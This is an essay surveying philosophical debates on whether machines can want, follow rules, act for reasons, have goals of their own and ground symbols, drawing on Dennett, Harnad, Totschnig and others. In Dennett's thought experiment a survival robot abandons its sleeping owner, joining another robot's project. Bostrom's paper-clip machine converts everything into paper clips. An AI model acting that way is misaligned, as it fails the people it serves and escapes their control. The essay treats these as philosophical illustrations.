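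The argument comes from David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot motivate anyone and can only find ways to satisfy the passions they already have. In *Machine wanting*, McShea adds that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions. Logic leads only from propositions to other propositions, so no chain of logic can end in a want. He concludes that a machine of pure logic will never have wants or goals.

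The point about propositions is not enough to rule out wants. The facts about the rain logically imply that you will get wet, but your *believing* it is a state of your brain, and no chain of logic ends in a brain state, just as none ends in a want. Yet McShea allows his logical being to think that the bear will eat it. If that being can have the physical states that go with its conclusions, McShea can't exclude wants merely because they are physical. He needs Hume's claim that no set of beliefs about the facts is enough to produce a want.

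Even if Hume was right, real computers do more than draw logical conclusions. They are physical objects, and their programs contain instructions as well as statements. The instruction "If the charge is below 15 percent, return to the dock" is neither true nor false, and it doesn't follow from any fact about batteries. It makes the vacuum cleaner move its wheels in response to a gauge reading, but whether it amounts to a want is an open question.

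McShea allows that machines could want things, but he thinks engineers will first have to understand the physical structure of systems that have goals. On his theory, all such systems consist of a small entity that moves inside a larger field, which directs it. For example, a homing torpedo moves through the sound that spreads out from a ship. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the sound still reaches it and directs it back, and it can start from anywhere within range. Philosophers call the ability to recover from errors persistence, and the ability to reach a goal from many starting points plasticity. The entity also needs some freedom to wander, since otherwise it would have no errors to recover from.

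*Teleology* applies the same idea to human wants. A man who sets out to post a letter stops to pick up his newspaper, takes a phone call and has to drive around a closed road, but he still gets to the post office. McShea suggests that the want is a large-scale field of some kind in the brain, and that whatever produces thoughts and actions lies inside it. This would fit with how wants usually change more slowly than thoughts, and how we can't get rid of them just by deciding to. He says that he is speculating. McShea (2016) wrote in the abstract of a talk, *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, that his theory suggests a strategy for finding the neural basis of wanting, but one that was "quite vague, and I have no idea how to implement it".

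*Machine wanting* allows that the field surrounding the entity could be virtual, inside a simulation, so a conventional computer might be able to want, or at least to simulate behaviour driven by wants. But McShea also thinks goal direction works better when the entity is physically inside the field, so a machine that wants might need a new kind of hardware.

By this standard, goals are very common. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl as slightly goal-directed, because gravity brings it there from wherever it starts. A dung beetle is far more goal-directed. It keeps a straight course away from the dung pile by the light of the Milky Way, and it contains many further layers of entities within fields. A vacuum cleaner that homes in on an infrared signal from its dock would come somewhere between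 the ball and the beetle.

But nobody thinks the ball wants to reach the bottom. McShea and Babcock describe wanting as a state with some push towards thought or action. They say it is present in many animals and leave open what else might have it. So a field may be necessary for wanting, but it isn't sufficient. The theory also leaves open whether a system's goal is its own, because the torpedo homes in on the ship just as persistently no matter who chose the target.

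According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is based on action rather than physical structure. In its simplest form, a person who tries to get a mango wants a mango. But people can crave a mango without trying to get one, so the theory has to refer to a disposition to act. If a desire is such a disposition, a machine with the right dispositions has desires whether or not it contains anything like a field. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* reviews the four main theories of desire and concludes that there are, on the whole, good reasons to accept that realistic AI systems can have intrinsic desires. It claims only that such systems would have minds in a minimal sense, without consciousness or emotions.

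### Following a rule and conforming to one

Baker ends by saying that computers can't lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes, since trying to avoid a mistake would mean intending to conform to a norm. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without trying to and can't get it wrong, whereas a diner working out a tip can get the percentage wrong. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, call the rock's behaviour rule-governed and the diner's rule-following.

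It is hard to say what makes the difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who is learning to add 2. In Seo and Thorson's version, a child continues the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 correctly up to 20. When she is asked to start again at 1,000, she writes 1,004 and 1,008. Her teacher objects, and she says that she is doing the same as before, because her rule was to add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. Her earlier answers fit this rule and infinitely many others.

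The teacher can't settle the matter by writing the rule as a computer program and saying that following the rule means producing the same numbers as the program. As Seo and Thorson point out, the code has to be read according to the rules of a programming language, and the same question arises about those rules. A real computer can also have design errors or break down. Suppose that on its thousandth run the vacuum cleaner docks at 30 percent instead of 15. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has failed to follow its rule or has followed a rule that changes after 999 runs. We say that it has malfunctioned because we know what its manufacturer intended.

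This would count against machines in particular only if people had something that settled which rule they were following. Saul Kripke argued in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein that they don't. He imagined a sceptic who asks how you know that by "plus" you have always meant addition, and not some other operation that matches addition on every sum you have done so far but gives 5 for 68 plus 57. Your past answers fit both operations, and so do any instructions you gave yourself, since you could have meant those differently too. Your disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle the question either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it right. A brain is as finite as a computer and can also go wrong, and it has no manufacturer whose intentions could determine what counts as a fault.

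The regress therefore applies to people as much as to code. Wittgenstein's readers disagree about how to stop it. Seo and Thorson think that a community stops it. A child learns what "go on in the same way" means by trying examples in front of people who correct her, and they, not she alone, judge whether she has understood. If she were the only judge, there would be no difference between following the rule and believing that she was following it.

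On this view a machine could also follow rules if it took part in such a community, and Seo and Thorson say that nothing excludes this. They denied that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, followed rules, because it had learned from a fixed collection of text without anyone questioning or correcting its usage. Companies have since trained their models on people's judgements of the models' answers, so the lack of correction is a weaker objection to these models, though such training is still some way from belonging to a community. Correction by a community may not be enough either, because Okrent objected to Brandom that it works only on a creature that already wants or needs something. If he is right, the rule-following argument leads back to whether a machine can have wants.

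### Acting for reasons

The claim that machines can't act for reasons also appears in the debate about weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that would choose their own targets. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. The second is that even if a weapon made moral decisions as well as people do, it would be wrong to use it, because it could not make those decisions for the right reasons.

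Purves and colleagues rely on two accounts of taking something as a reason. On the first, you have a belief-like attitude that a consideration counts in favour of an act. On the second, the consideration strikes you as salient when you think about the act. They say that AI can do neither. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath sent to war, who may be an effective soldier but would still make us uneasy because moral reasons don't move him.

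The comparison shows that doing the right thing is different from doing it for the right reason. But a sociopath still has reasons. He may fight for money or because he enjoys it, which are the wrong reasons, or at least not moral ones. The example therefore doesn't support the claim that a machine can't act for any reason at all. *Moral zombies* argues for that claim on the ground that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. This requirement would exclude any machine without feelings, but Semler rejects it, arguing that a being without consciousness could respond to moral reasons.

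*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) accepts that the weapons have no reasons but disputes what follows from that. It argues that because soldiers don't always act as they should, it may be better to send a machine that can't act for the wrong reason than people who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This may be a good argument about war, but it doesn't try to show that a machine could have a reason.

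Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, are more willing to allow that it could. They define an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by chemistry and biology, since it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito had deliberated. A hiccup has causes in the stomach but no reasons. If someone holds his breath to stop the hiccups, however, his behaviour has causes in his brain and can also be explained by his having heard that this works. His reasons don't have to be good, but they must be coherent and reasonable to attribute to him.

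Because both explanations can be true of the same behaviour, a robot could act for reasons even if its circuits fully determined what it did, just as the man with hiccups could if his neurons fully determined what he did. But Hooker and Kim don't think that a robot acts for a reason whenever its neural network selects an action. They consider the network's output a cause of the behaviour, not a reason for it, much as a bad memory might make someone avoid a bridge without his ever considering why. To act for reasons, the robot would have to produce reasons for its actions, check them for coherence and be governed by the result. It would also need to have beliefs about matters of fact and work out what would happen if everyone acted as it did, but it wouldn't need feelings.

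The result must govern what the machine does. A machine could choose an action by one process and afterwards compose a plausible reason for it by another, but only the first process would explain the action. Davidson's condition applies here too, since the man with hiccups acts for his reason only if he holds his breath because of it.

Hooker and Kim also ask for more coherence than agency seems to require. They hold that a reason must still work if everyone who had it acted the same way. An ambulance that uses its siren to save time on routine journeys fails this test, because if all ambulances did so, drivers would ignore sirens and the ambulances would save no time. Hooker and Kim infer that unethical behaviour isn't action. But a man who lies because it is convenient seems to have an intelligible reason, and we blame him because he acted on it. One can drop this part of their theory and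 keep the idea of two explanations.

Hooker and Kim call building a machine that meets their conditions extremely daunting, and suggest that engineers may succeed only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. A robot vacuum cleaner that met the conditions would be responsive to reasons. It could weigh its low charge against the two square metres still to clean, and dock because of what it had concluded. But Hooker and Kim reject the common definition of an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals, so their conditions don't require the robot to have any purpose beyond its owner's wish for a clean floor. Whether this makes it different from a person is open to dispute, because people didn't choose all of their goals either.

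## Dennett's survival robot and the origin of human goals

Sceptics about machine agency often appeal to the origin of a machine's goals. On their view, as *Machine Intentions* describes it, a machine has at most an agency derived from its designer's, even if it sometimes surprises the designer. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett argued that this reasoning would count against people too, since they didn't design themselves.

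### A robot built to carry a sleeper

Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the 25th century, and that the only way to live that long is to lie unconscious in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for four centuries. Your children and grandchildren will die long before then, and you can't assume that later descendants will care about you. You could put the capsule in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger. Dennett notes that these two strategies roughly correspond to those of plants and animals.

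You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans in conditions you can't foresee. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and fresh water, or form alliances with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals. Some could take a century, and some may turn out badly for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

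Dennett aimed the story at philosophers such as Searle and Fodor, who held that artefacts have only derived intentionality. They have to say that the robot only seems to plan and decide, because you built it to keep you alive and all its other goals come from that one. But in 1976 Richard Dawkins described organisms, including people, as survival machines for their genes. We have eyes, appetites and brains because these helped our ancestors' genes get copied. So if the robot's goals are derived because it exists to serve you, ours are derived too, and if ours are still our own, the robot's could be as well.

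Dennett concludes that the robot's goals and human goals are both derived. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes him as saying we can call our intentionality real, provided we recognize that it comes from natural selection. Someone else might find it obvious that people have goals of their own and conclude that a goal can come from outside and still be one's own. Either way, the sceptic can't use the outside origin of a machine's goals to distinguish machines from people.

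The parallel also covers disobedience, since the robot may end up abandoning you and people use contraception, which does nothing for their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines, because nobody disputes that our bodies come from a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. He adds that people do disagree about how important this is. Most of his philosophical critics also dispute its importance, so the biology alone can't settle the matter.

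### The intentional stance

Dennett's argument relies on his view of what it is to have a goal. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and what you know of the thing's construction. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what it was designed to do. For example, you can expect a robot vacuum cleaner to dock when its battery falls to 15 percent without knowing how its circuits work. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

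If the survival robot ran short of fuel and had detected some behind a hill, you could predict that it would go round the hill, even though you couldn't write down its movements for the year 2300. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett defends two constraints on the goals people can attribute to a system. The interpreter must assume that the system is rational, and must not attribute richer thoughts than its behaviour calls for. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett called these constraints extremely mild, and Dennett replied that they were not mild at all. Dennett describes purpose as neither an illusion nor something real and irreducible.

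Dennett's best-known illustration is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where it cannot distinguish quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa. Once a Panamanian company has chosen it to collect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Few philosophers would look for a deeper fact about what its internal state means, and Dennett challenges them to say what about people would supply such a fact.

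Animals are a harder case because they have no owners. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly, or it may have rightly signalled a small dark moving thing, in which case the mistake comes later, in the frog's brain. Evolution favoured frogs that snapped at such things because enough of them were flies. That history fits both descriptions, and Dennett thinks there is no further fact that would decide between them.

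Ruth Millikan, who also bases meaning on natural selection and whose work Dennett drew on, disagrees with him. She writes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that he treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance. On her reading, Dennett thinks that even saying what evolution designed something for requires interpretation, which always leaves some freedom.

But one can find the stance useful without accepting that there are no deeper facts. With the vacuum cleaner, the manufacturer's purpose and the robot's behaviour nearly always lead to the same predictions. Suppose, though, that the survival robot has joined another robot's project and left your capsule in a cave. If you still predict its behaviour from your wish to reach 2401, you will get it wrong, because your goal no longer explains what it does. We would still need to ask whether the new goal is the robot's own,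 or only one it has picked up from another machine.

### Natural selection has no intentions

The most obvious objection is that natural selection, unlike the person who built the robot, doesn't want anything. A road sign to Paris gets its meaning from people who have thoughts about Paris. Our goals could be derived in that sense only if something had them before us, and genes don't have goals.

Fodor raised a version of this objection in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), arguing that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything in Dennett's evolutionary account. In *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), Dennett takes Fodor's complaint to be that natural selection contains no representations. He replies that this is the chief beauty of Darwin's theory, which explains how meaning can arise by small steps from things that have none.

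Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight, but he thinks we can still say that hearts evolved because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic noise. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, he also argues that human designers are less different from evolution than we suppose. Some engineers have brilliant insights into the reasons for and against a design, while others work by habit and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. The title of Dennett (2009), *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, comes from a Victorian critic of Darwin who was appalled by the idea that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how.

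This account explains well how purposes could arise without anyone intending them, but it makes "derived" the wrong word for them. Dennett admitted that it was embarrassing to derive our intentionality from genes, which only behave *as if* they had any. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that he fails to show that human thoughts have only derived content. It also argues that even if we are born with some representations, they are not representations for our genes, because genes don't use them. So Dennett's argument shows that our goals have a cause outside us, but not that they are derived from anyone else's goals.

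A sceptic could then say that people have original goals and machines don't because only machines were designed. But engineers produce some programs by artificial evolution, in which a computer copies code with random changes, discards the versions that do badly and uses the rest for the next generation. *Machine Intentions* says that strictly speaking such programs have no programmer. Somebody still chose the test that decided which versions survived, which nobody did for our ancestors. Even so, it would be strange if a program's origin decided whether it had original goals, when an evolved program might be identical to one that someone had typed in.

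Nanay objects on different grounds. He says an outside explanation isn't enough to make something derived. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He thinks a computer's intentionality is derived in a stronger sense, because the programmer's design is *sufficient* to explain what the computer is supposed to do. If Dennett is right, natural selection must likewise be sufficient to explain what our minds are supposed to do.

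Some philosophers of biology doubt that selection even helps explain why we have the traits we do. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharp teeth, and her sister, who lacks them, starves. On his view, the survivor's daughter has sharp teeth because she inherited the mutation, not because her aunt died. Nanay has argued against Sober that selection can explain such traits when resources are limited, so here he says only that Dennett depends on a disputed view.

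His main objection is about types. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because its manufacturer designed corkscrews of that type to open them. Your heart is for pumping blood because evolution selected hearts for pumping, but this requires your heart to be the same type of thing as your ancestors' hearts. Shape can't make them the same type, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are different types of limb. Counting only recent ancestors would be circular, because the cutoff would have to fall where the limb began to be useful for something else, which presupposes the notion of function we were trying to explain.

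The circle is a serious problem for anyone who wants evolution to fix exactly what each organ is for, but Dennett doesn't want that. He compares the drinks machine in Panama to the panda's thumb, which started out as a wrist bone and evolved a new use. He denies that it was ever *really* a wrist bone, or that it is *really* a thumb now. He could also reply that Nanay's contrast is much clearer for a corkscrew than for the survival robot. Your design explains why the robot is supposed to protect you, but not the treaty it negotiated with its rivals in 2250 or what it is now supposed to do under that treaty. Nanay accepts that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think.

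### Having an origin and having a master

Another objection is that an agent can get its goals from a source without being answerable to that source. If the robot abandons you, it has failed you, and you would be entitled to complain if you woke up. Genes have no such claim on anyone, so a couple who decide not to have children have not failed their genes.

One reply, suggested by Dennett's story, is that having someone to disappoint isn't enough to make a goal borrowed. Suppose your capsule fails after 50 years and you die without the robot noticing. It goes on finding fuel, avoiding floods and guarding the capsule exactly as before, but it no longer has anyone to answer to. If its goals weren't its own only because it answered to you, they would have become its own when you died, even though nothing in the robot had changed. Similarly, some parents have a child so that someone will take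 over the farm. They may feel let down if she becomes a dentist, but if she stays on the farm because she loves it, her goal is still hers.

The objection still identifies a weakness in the robot's case. So far the robot has only a standard that you installed, whereas the daughter has something of her own that makes farming matter to her. Fred Dretske thought that a machine couldn't have this when it was first switched on but could acquire it by learning. Others look for its source in the way living things maintain themselves. Thompson (2012) lists "autopoiesis versus selfish genes" among the issues that divided Dennett from the biologist Francisco Varela. Autopoiesis is an organism's continual production of itself.

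### Can a machine change its final goal?

People can also change their minds about what they live for. Someone might devote years to a political cause and then give it up for her family. If the robot could never make a change like this, its goals would be fixed from outside in a way that ours are not.

Many writers on AI believe that a fully rational machine would never change its goal. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes the popular picture of a rational agent that always tries to maximize its expected utility, a number that measures how good it expects an outcome to be by the standard of its goal. Such an agent judges every action by its present goal, and it would be less likely to achieve that goal if it adopted another, so it never chooses to. Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine that has the goal of making paper clips and turns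 the whole universe into them without ever reconsidering. Bostrom and others say that humans do change their goals because evolution left us with a jumble of instincts and influences, so we never had a single final goal.

Wolfhart Totschnig disagrees in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). In AI and robotics, "autonomous" usually means able to work towards a fixed goal without human guidance. Philosophers use the word for the ability to decide on one's own goal. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could have this ability too, and he thinks its goals would then depend on that understanding.

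To begin with, they would depend on it for their meaning. If a machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, it is not clear whether the machine is still making paper clips. Technical definitions only postpone the problem, because they rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Nobody today could carry out an order that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, without first deciding what the person who gave the order would have wanted. The survival robot could face the same difficulty if you told it to keep you alive but didn't say whether you would still count as alive after it had gradually replaced your failing brain with electronics.

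Totschnig also thinks that a machine that understood what goals are would know that a goal has force only because of some value it serves. If the machine could find no such value behind the goal of making paper clips, it would abandon that goal.

The point about meaning is persuasive, but a machine that reinterprets its goal is still trying to achieve it, as a judge may reinterpret a law without repealing it. The claim about acceptance would allow a machine to actually change its goal, but Totschnig doesn't establish the assumption behind it, that a machine which saw no value in its goal would stop pursuing it. Hume would deny this. McShea's logical being knows that the bear will eat it and doesn't care, and a machine might likewise know that nothing justifies making paper clips and still make them.

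However, the argument for fixed goals shows only that an agent that judges everything by one final goal won't choose to replace it. It leaves open whether the goal can change in some other way, as when the rival robot talks yours out of its mission, and whether engineers have to build machines with a single final goal. Alan Turing considered a similar puzzle in 1950, asking how a machine can learn if its rules determine how it will react whatever happens to it, and so seem unable to change. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental than the ones that don't, and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. A machine could similarly have changeable goals and fixed rules for revising them.

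Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig on a research ethics blog, suspects that the whole debate projects human self-images onto future AI. He reads Totschnig as objecting that the paper clip machine is modeled on today's machines when it should be modeled on our own general intelligence. The suspicion is fair to both sides, since each argues from a picture of what an intelligent agent must be like, whereas whether a particular machine can revise its goals depends on how it works.

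Even if a designer gave a machine its goals and wrote the rules for revising them, that isn't enough to show that the goals aren't the machine's own. People didn't choose what they find convincing either. A woman who leaves politics for her family does so because of a temperament and an upbringing that she didn't pick. The vacuum cleaner's docking threshold is a poor candidate for a goal of its own because nothing in the robot would resist or even register a change from 15 percent to 50. That would be just as true if the robot had assembled itself by accident.

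## Harnad's proposal to connect symbols to the senses

For Dennett, the survival robot believes there is fuel behind the hill if assuming so lets us reliably predict its behaviour. The psychologist Stevan Harnad thinks this is not enough. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no such rule, and we can describe almost anything as following some rule. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) adds that behaviour may look purposeful or meaningful to us without being either. He wanted to know what a machine would need inside it for its symbols to mean something without our interpreting them.

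### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Suppose you have to learn Chinese with only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. You look up the character for "zebra" and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes". You look those up and find more characters, and however long you go on, you only get from one meaningless shape to another.

Harnad thinks the task would be difficult if you already spoke another language. Cryptologists have done something like it with ancient scripts, but they know what people tend to write about and how often common words turn up. He thinks the task would be impossible if Chinese had to be your first language. A program that only manipulates symbols is in the second position. He says the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature to work from, a claim that now bears on language models.

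The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols can have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who read them. Harnad uses "symbol" in a strict sense. A symbol has an arbitrary shape, the system combines it with others by explicit rules that depend only on shape, and we can interpret all the combinations systematically. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his target is therefore narrower than that of the Chinese room argument, which Searle also aimed at neural networks, and that Harnad, unlike Searle, offered a solution.

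Fodor and others had said that symbols get their meaning from connecting the system to the world in the right way. Harnad doesn't deny this, but he thinks it makes the hardest part sound as simple as plugging in a camera. He says that if every word in the dictionary's definitions were already connected to the world in the right way, you would hardly need the words being defined.

### From images to names

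Harnad's solution begins with *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of what reaches the senses. A horse casts a shape on your retina, and the shape changes as the horse turns or walks away. A system could judge whether two shapes are the same, and how similar they are, by laying one copy over another and measuring the mismatch. It could do this without knowing what a horse is and without anyone inside it looking at the copies.

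To recognize a horse, the system needs a filter as well as sensory copies, because there are too many copies and those of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. The filter keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever the system might confuse with them. Harnad calls its output a *categorical representation*. He thinks we learn most of these filters, because evolution may have supplied some but could hardly have prepared us for every kind of thing we might need to recognize.

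The system can then attach an arbitrary name, or *elementary symbol*, to each kind. But a system that produces "horse" whenever its filter detects one is not yet saying that the thing is a horse. Harnad says that an iconic representation doesn't mean a horse any more than a camera's image does, and that a set of names that can't be combined is "just an inert taxonomy". To have meaning, the names have to combine into statements about which things belong to which categories, which he calls *symbolic representations*.

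Harnad's example is the zebra. Suppose a girl has learned from experience to recognize horses and stripes, and someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. In principle, she could identify the first zebra she met. The word "zebra" gets its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad thinks the rest of the language could be connected in the same way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all". He holds that some words must be elementary symbols, but he doesn't insist that "horse" is one of them.

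The proposal makes meaning less dependent on an interpreter. In an ordinary database of animals, you could read "horse" as "mule" throughout, and nothing inside the computer would prove you wrong. If a robot says "horse" in front of horses and "not a horse" in front of mules, that reading doesn't fit what it does.

The robot vacuum cleaner meets part of this standard, since its threshold sorts charge levels into low and sufficient. But it can't combine "low" with anything else to make a statement, so on Harnad's account the "low" state doesn't mean "my charge is low", even though it is connected to the battery.

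A common objection to Harnad's filters is that the features they are supposed to find don't exist. Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to everything we call a game, and the same might be true of horses. Harnad replies that we sort horses from other animals by looking, so something in what we see must distinguish them, and that a more abstract kind such as "game" may depend on other words instead. Neural networks have since learned to pick out horses in photographs, which supports him, but they may use a weighted mixture of many cues rather than a feature that all horses share.

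### Networks that learn categories

Harnad did not present a filter in 1990, but he suggested that a neural network could learn one. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the inputs produce the right outputs.

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, tested the idea on eight "lines" of different lengths. They first trained each network to reproduce each line, then measured how far apart each pair of lines was in the activity of the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Next they trained the network to give the four shorter lines one name and the four longer lines another, and measured again. Lines with the same name had moved closer together, and lines with different names further apart.

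Human perception has a similar property. The same difference in wavelength looks bigger if it crosses the border between yellow and green than if it falls within yellow. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Harnad and his colleagues found it in their networks with all six codings of the lines they tried. It appeared even when they stopped training as soon as the network could separate the two groups. It also appeared when they gave the network more hidden units than inputs, so it wasn't just a result of compressing the data. The effect was weaker, and missing for some of the codings, when they compared separate sets of networks before and after learning the names. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin got much the same result with twelve lines and three categories in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (1995). They also reported that people who learned to sort unfamiliar textures,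 or to tell male chicks from female ones, came to see members of a category as more alike or members of different categories as less alike.

It is harder to say what this has to do with meaning. In *Neural network models of categorical perception*, Damper and Harnad found that several different mechanisms produce the effect and suggested that any sufficiently powerful learning system might show it. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) wrote that it was still unclear whether sorting things into categories requires the effect or merely produces it.

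The inputs are also a problem. In one of the codings, a line of length 4 was the string 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. Only the experimenters' description makes that string a length rather than a temperature or a battery charge, so the networks had the same problem that Harnad wanted to solve. He would expect a robot's camera to supply the missing connection, but the experiments tested only what might happen to the signal afterwards.

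Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested the step from "horse" to "zebra". They trained ten networks to name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles from images of 50 by 50 pixels, correcting the networks' mistakes. They call this "sensorimotor toil". Then they taught the networks two more words without any images, by always pairing "circle" and "square" with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". They call this "symbolic theft", because the learner gets a new category without working for it.

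Finally, they showed the networks the images alone. The networks gave the right new name 92 percent of the time, although no image had come with that name in training. The researchers also trained comparison networks that skipped the stage of naming shapes from images. These networks had learned which words go together, like someone with only a dictionary, and they were right 63 percent of the time with just two names to choose between.

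This is good evidence that a word learned only through other words can apply to things if those other words already do. But the task was fairly easy. Even before the networks learned the new words, circles and squares were closer to each other in the hidden units than either was to ellipses or rectangles, and Cangelosi and colleagues accept that this gave the networks a head start. The networks also learned "symmetric" by pairing it with other names, not from a sentence that could be true or false, so by Harnad's 1990 standard it might be only another label.

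### How many words need a direct connection?

If some words need a direct connection to the world and the rest can be learned from definitions, a dictionary should show how many words need that connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) set out a method for finding this number. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied it to four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), including two smaller ones made for people with a limited vocabulary.

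They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. Some definitions form circles. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", you can't learn either word from it unless you already know the other. So you need to know at least one word in every circle, and the smallest set of words that meets this condition is the smallest vocabulary from which you could learn the rest.

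To make the search easier, the researchers first removed every word that appears in no definition. This left other words with nothing to define, so they removed those too, and repeated the process until no such words remained. They call what is left the kernel. It contains about a tenth of the dictionary, and the smallest set is a small part of the kernel.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
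|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, the smallest set is between 1 and 2 percent of the words analysed. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are approximate, because no known method finds the smallest set quickly, and several days of computing produced only a nearly optimal answer. Each dictionary also has a huge number of smallest sets, so there is no single list of words that everybody has to learn first.

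The numbers are low partly because the researchers used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered collection of words, without "if", "not" or any grammar. Someone who knew the 373 words and nothing else about English could not tell a definition of "predator" from a definition of "prey" if both used the same words.

Many of the words in the sets are less concrete than one might expect if people learn their first words through the senses. Between half and 84 percent of each set came from what the researchers call the core of the kernel, a large group of words that all lead to one another through their definitions. People learn core words early and use them often, but these words are on average less concrete than the rest of the kernel. The core words in the smallest sets were even less concrete than core words picked at random.

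Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim only that such a set would be enough in principle, not that children learn this way. The result still raises some difficulty for Harnad's proposal, because if a circle of definitions contains only abstract words, you have to learn at least one of them without a definition. They suggest that you could learn abstract words from examples too, as when someone says "that's good fortune" of one event and "that's misfortune" of another. A robot that learned "misfortune" this way would need a filter for something much less visible than stripes.

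### The robotic Turing test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether we can tell its written conversation from a person's. Harnad thinks we can't learn from this test whether the machine's words are connected to things, since only symbols go in and out. His *Total Turing Test* also covers what people can do with the things they talk about, such as picking out a zebra in a field. The candidate has to be a robot that can tell objects apart, handle them, name them and describe them as well as we can.

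Harnad holds that a robot that passed the test would have grounded symbols, whose meanings would belong to the robot and not depend on anyone's interpretation. But he adds that this would be "no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning", only as close as we can ever hope to get. In later work he explains that, unlike a printed page, a person who understands a word can pick out what it refers to and is conscious. Cognitive science may explain how we pick out what words refer to, but he doubts that it can explain what difference consciousness makes to anything we do. If consciousness makes no difference to behaviour, no test of behaviour can detect it.

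Whether the robot's words would lack anything seems to depend on the word. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give the example of "Schadenfreude", which we can define as glee at another's misfortune. To teach someone "glee", they say, you point to people who look and act gleeful and have reason to, and to others who don't. A robot could learn to sort faces and situations this way. But they also say that you have to experience a new sensation yourself to know what a word for it means, and a robot without feelings would never have experienced glee.

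The word "horse" is different, because horses are not sensations. If the robot recognized horses, reasoned about them and corrected its mistakes about them, its word would be about horses whether or not the robot felt anything. So a robot could pass the test for having meanings of its own and still lack what Harnad calls subjective meaning.

### Mushrooms and toadstools

Suppose engineers build a robot along these lines to gather mushrooms. It has a camera and a network that has learned to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous toadstools. It can say "this is a toadstool", and it can recognize a new species from a description in words it already knows. Harnad's proposal explains how the robot could do all this, but not why it would have any reason to pick the mushroom and leave the toadstool.

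Harnad says little about action in his 1990 paper. In a note, he writes that motor skills are no doubt as important as perceptual ones, and he assumes his account of the senses will also apply to them. But even a full account of how a robot controls its arm would not explain why it should reach for one thing rather than another.

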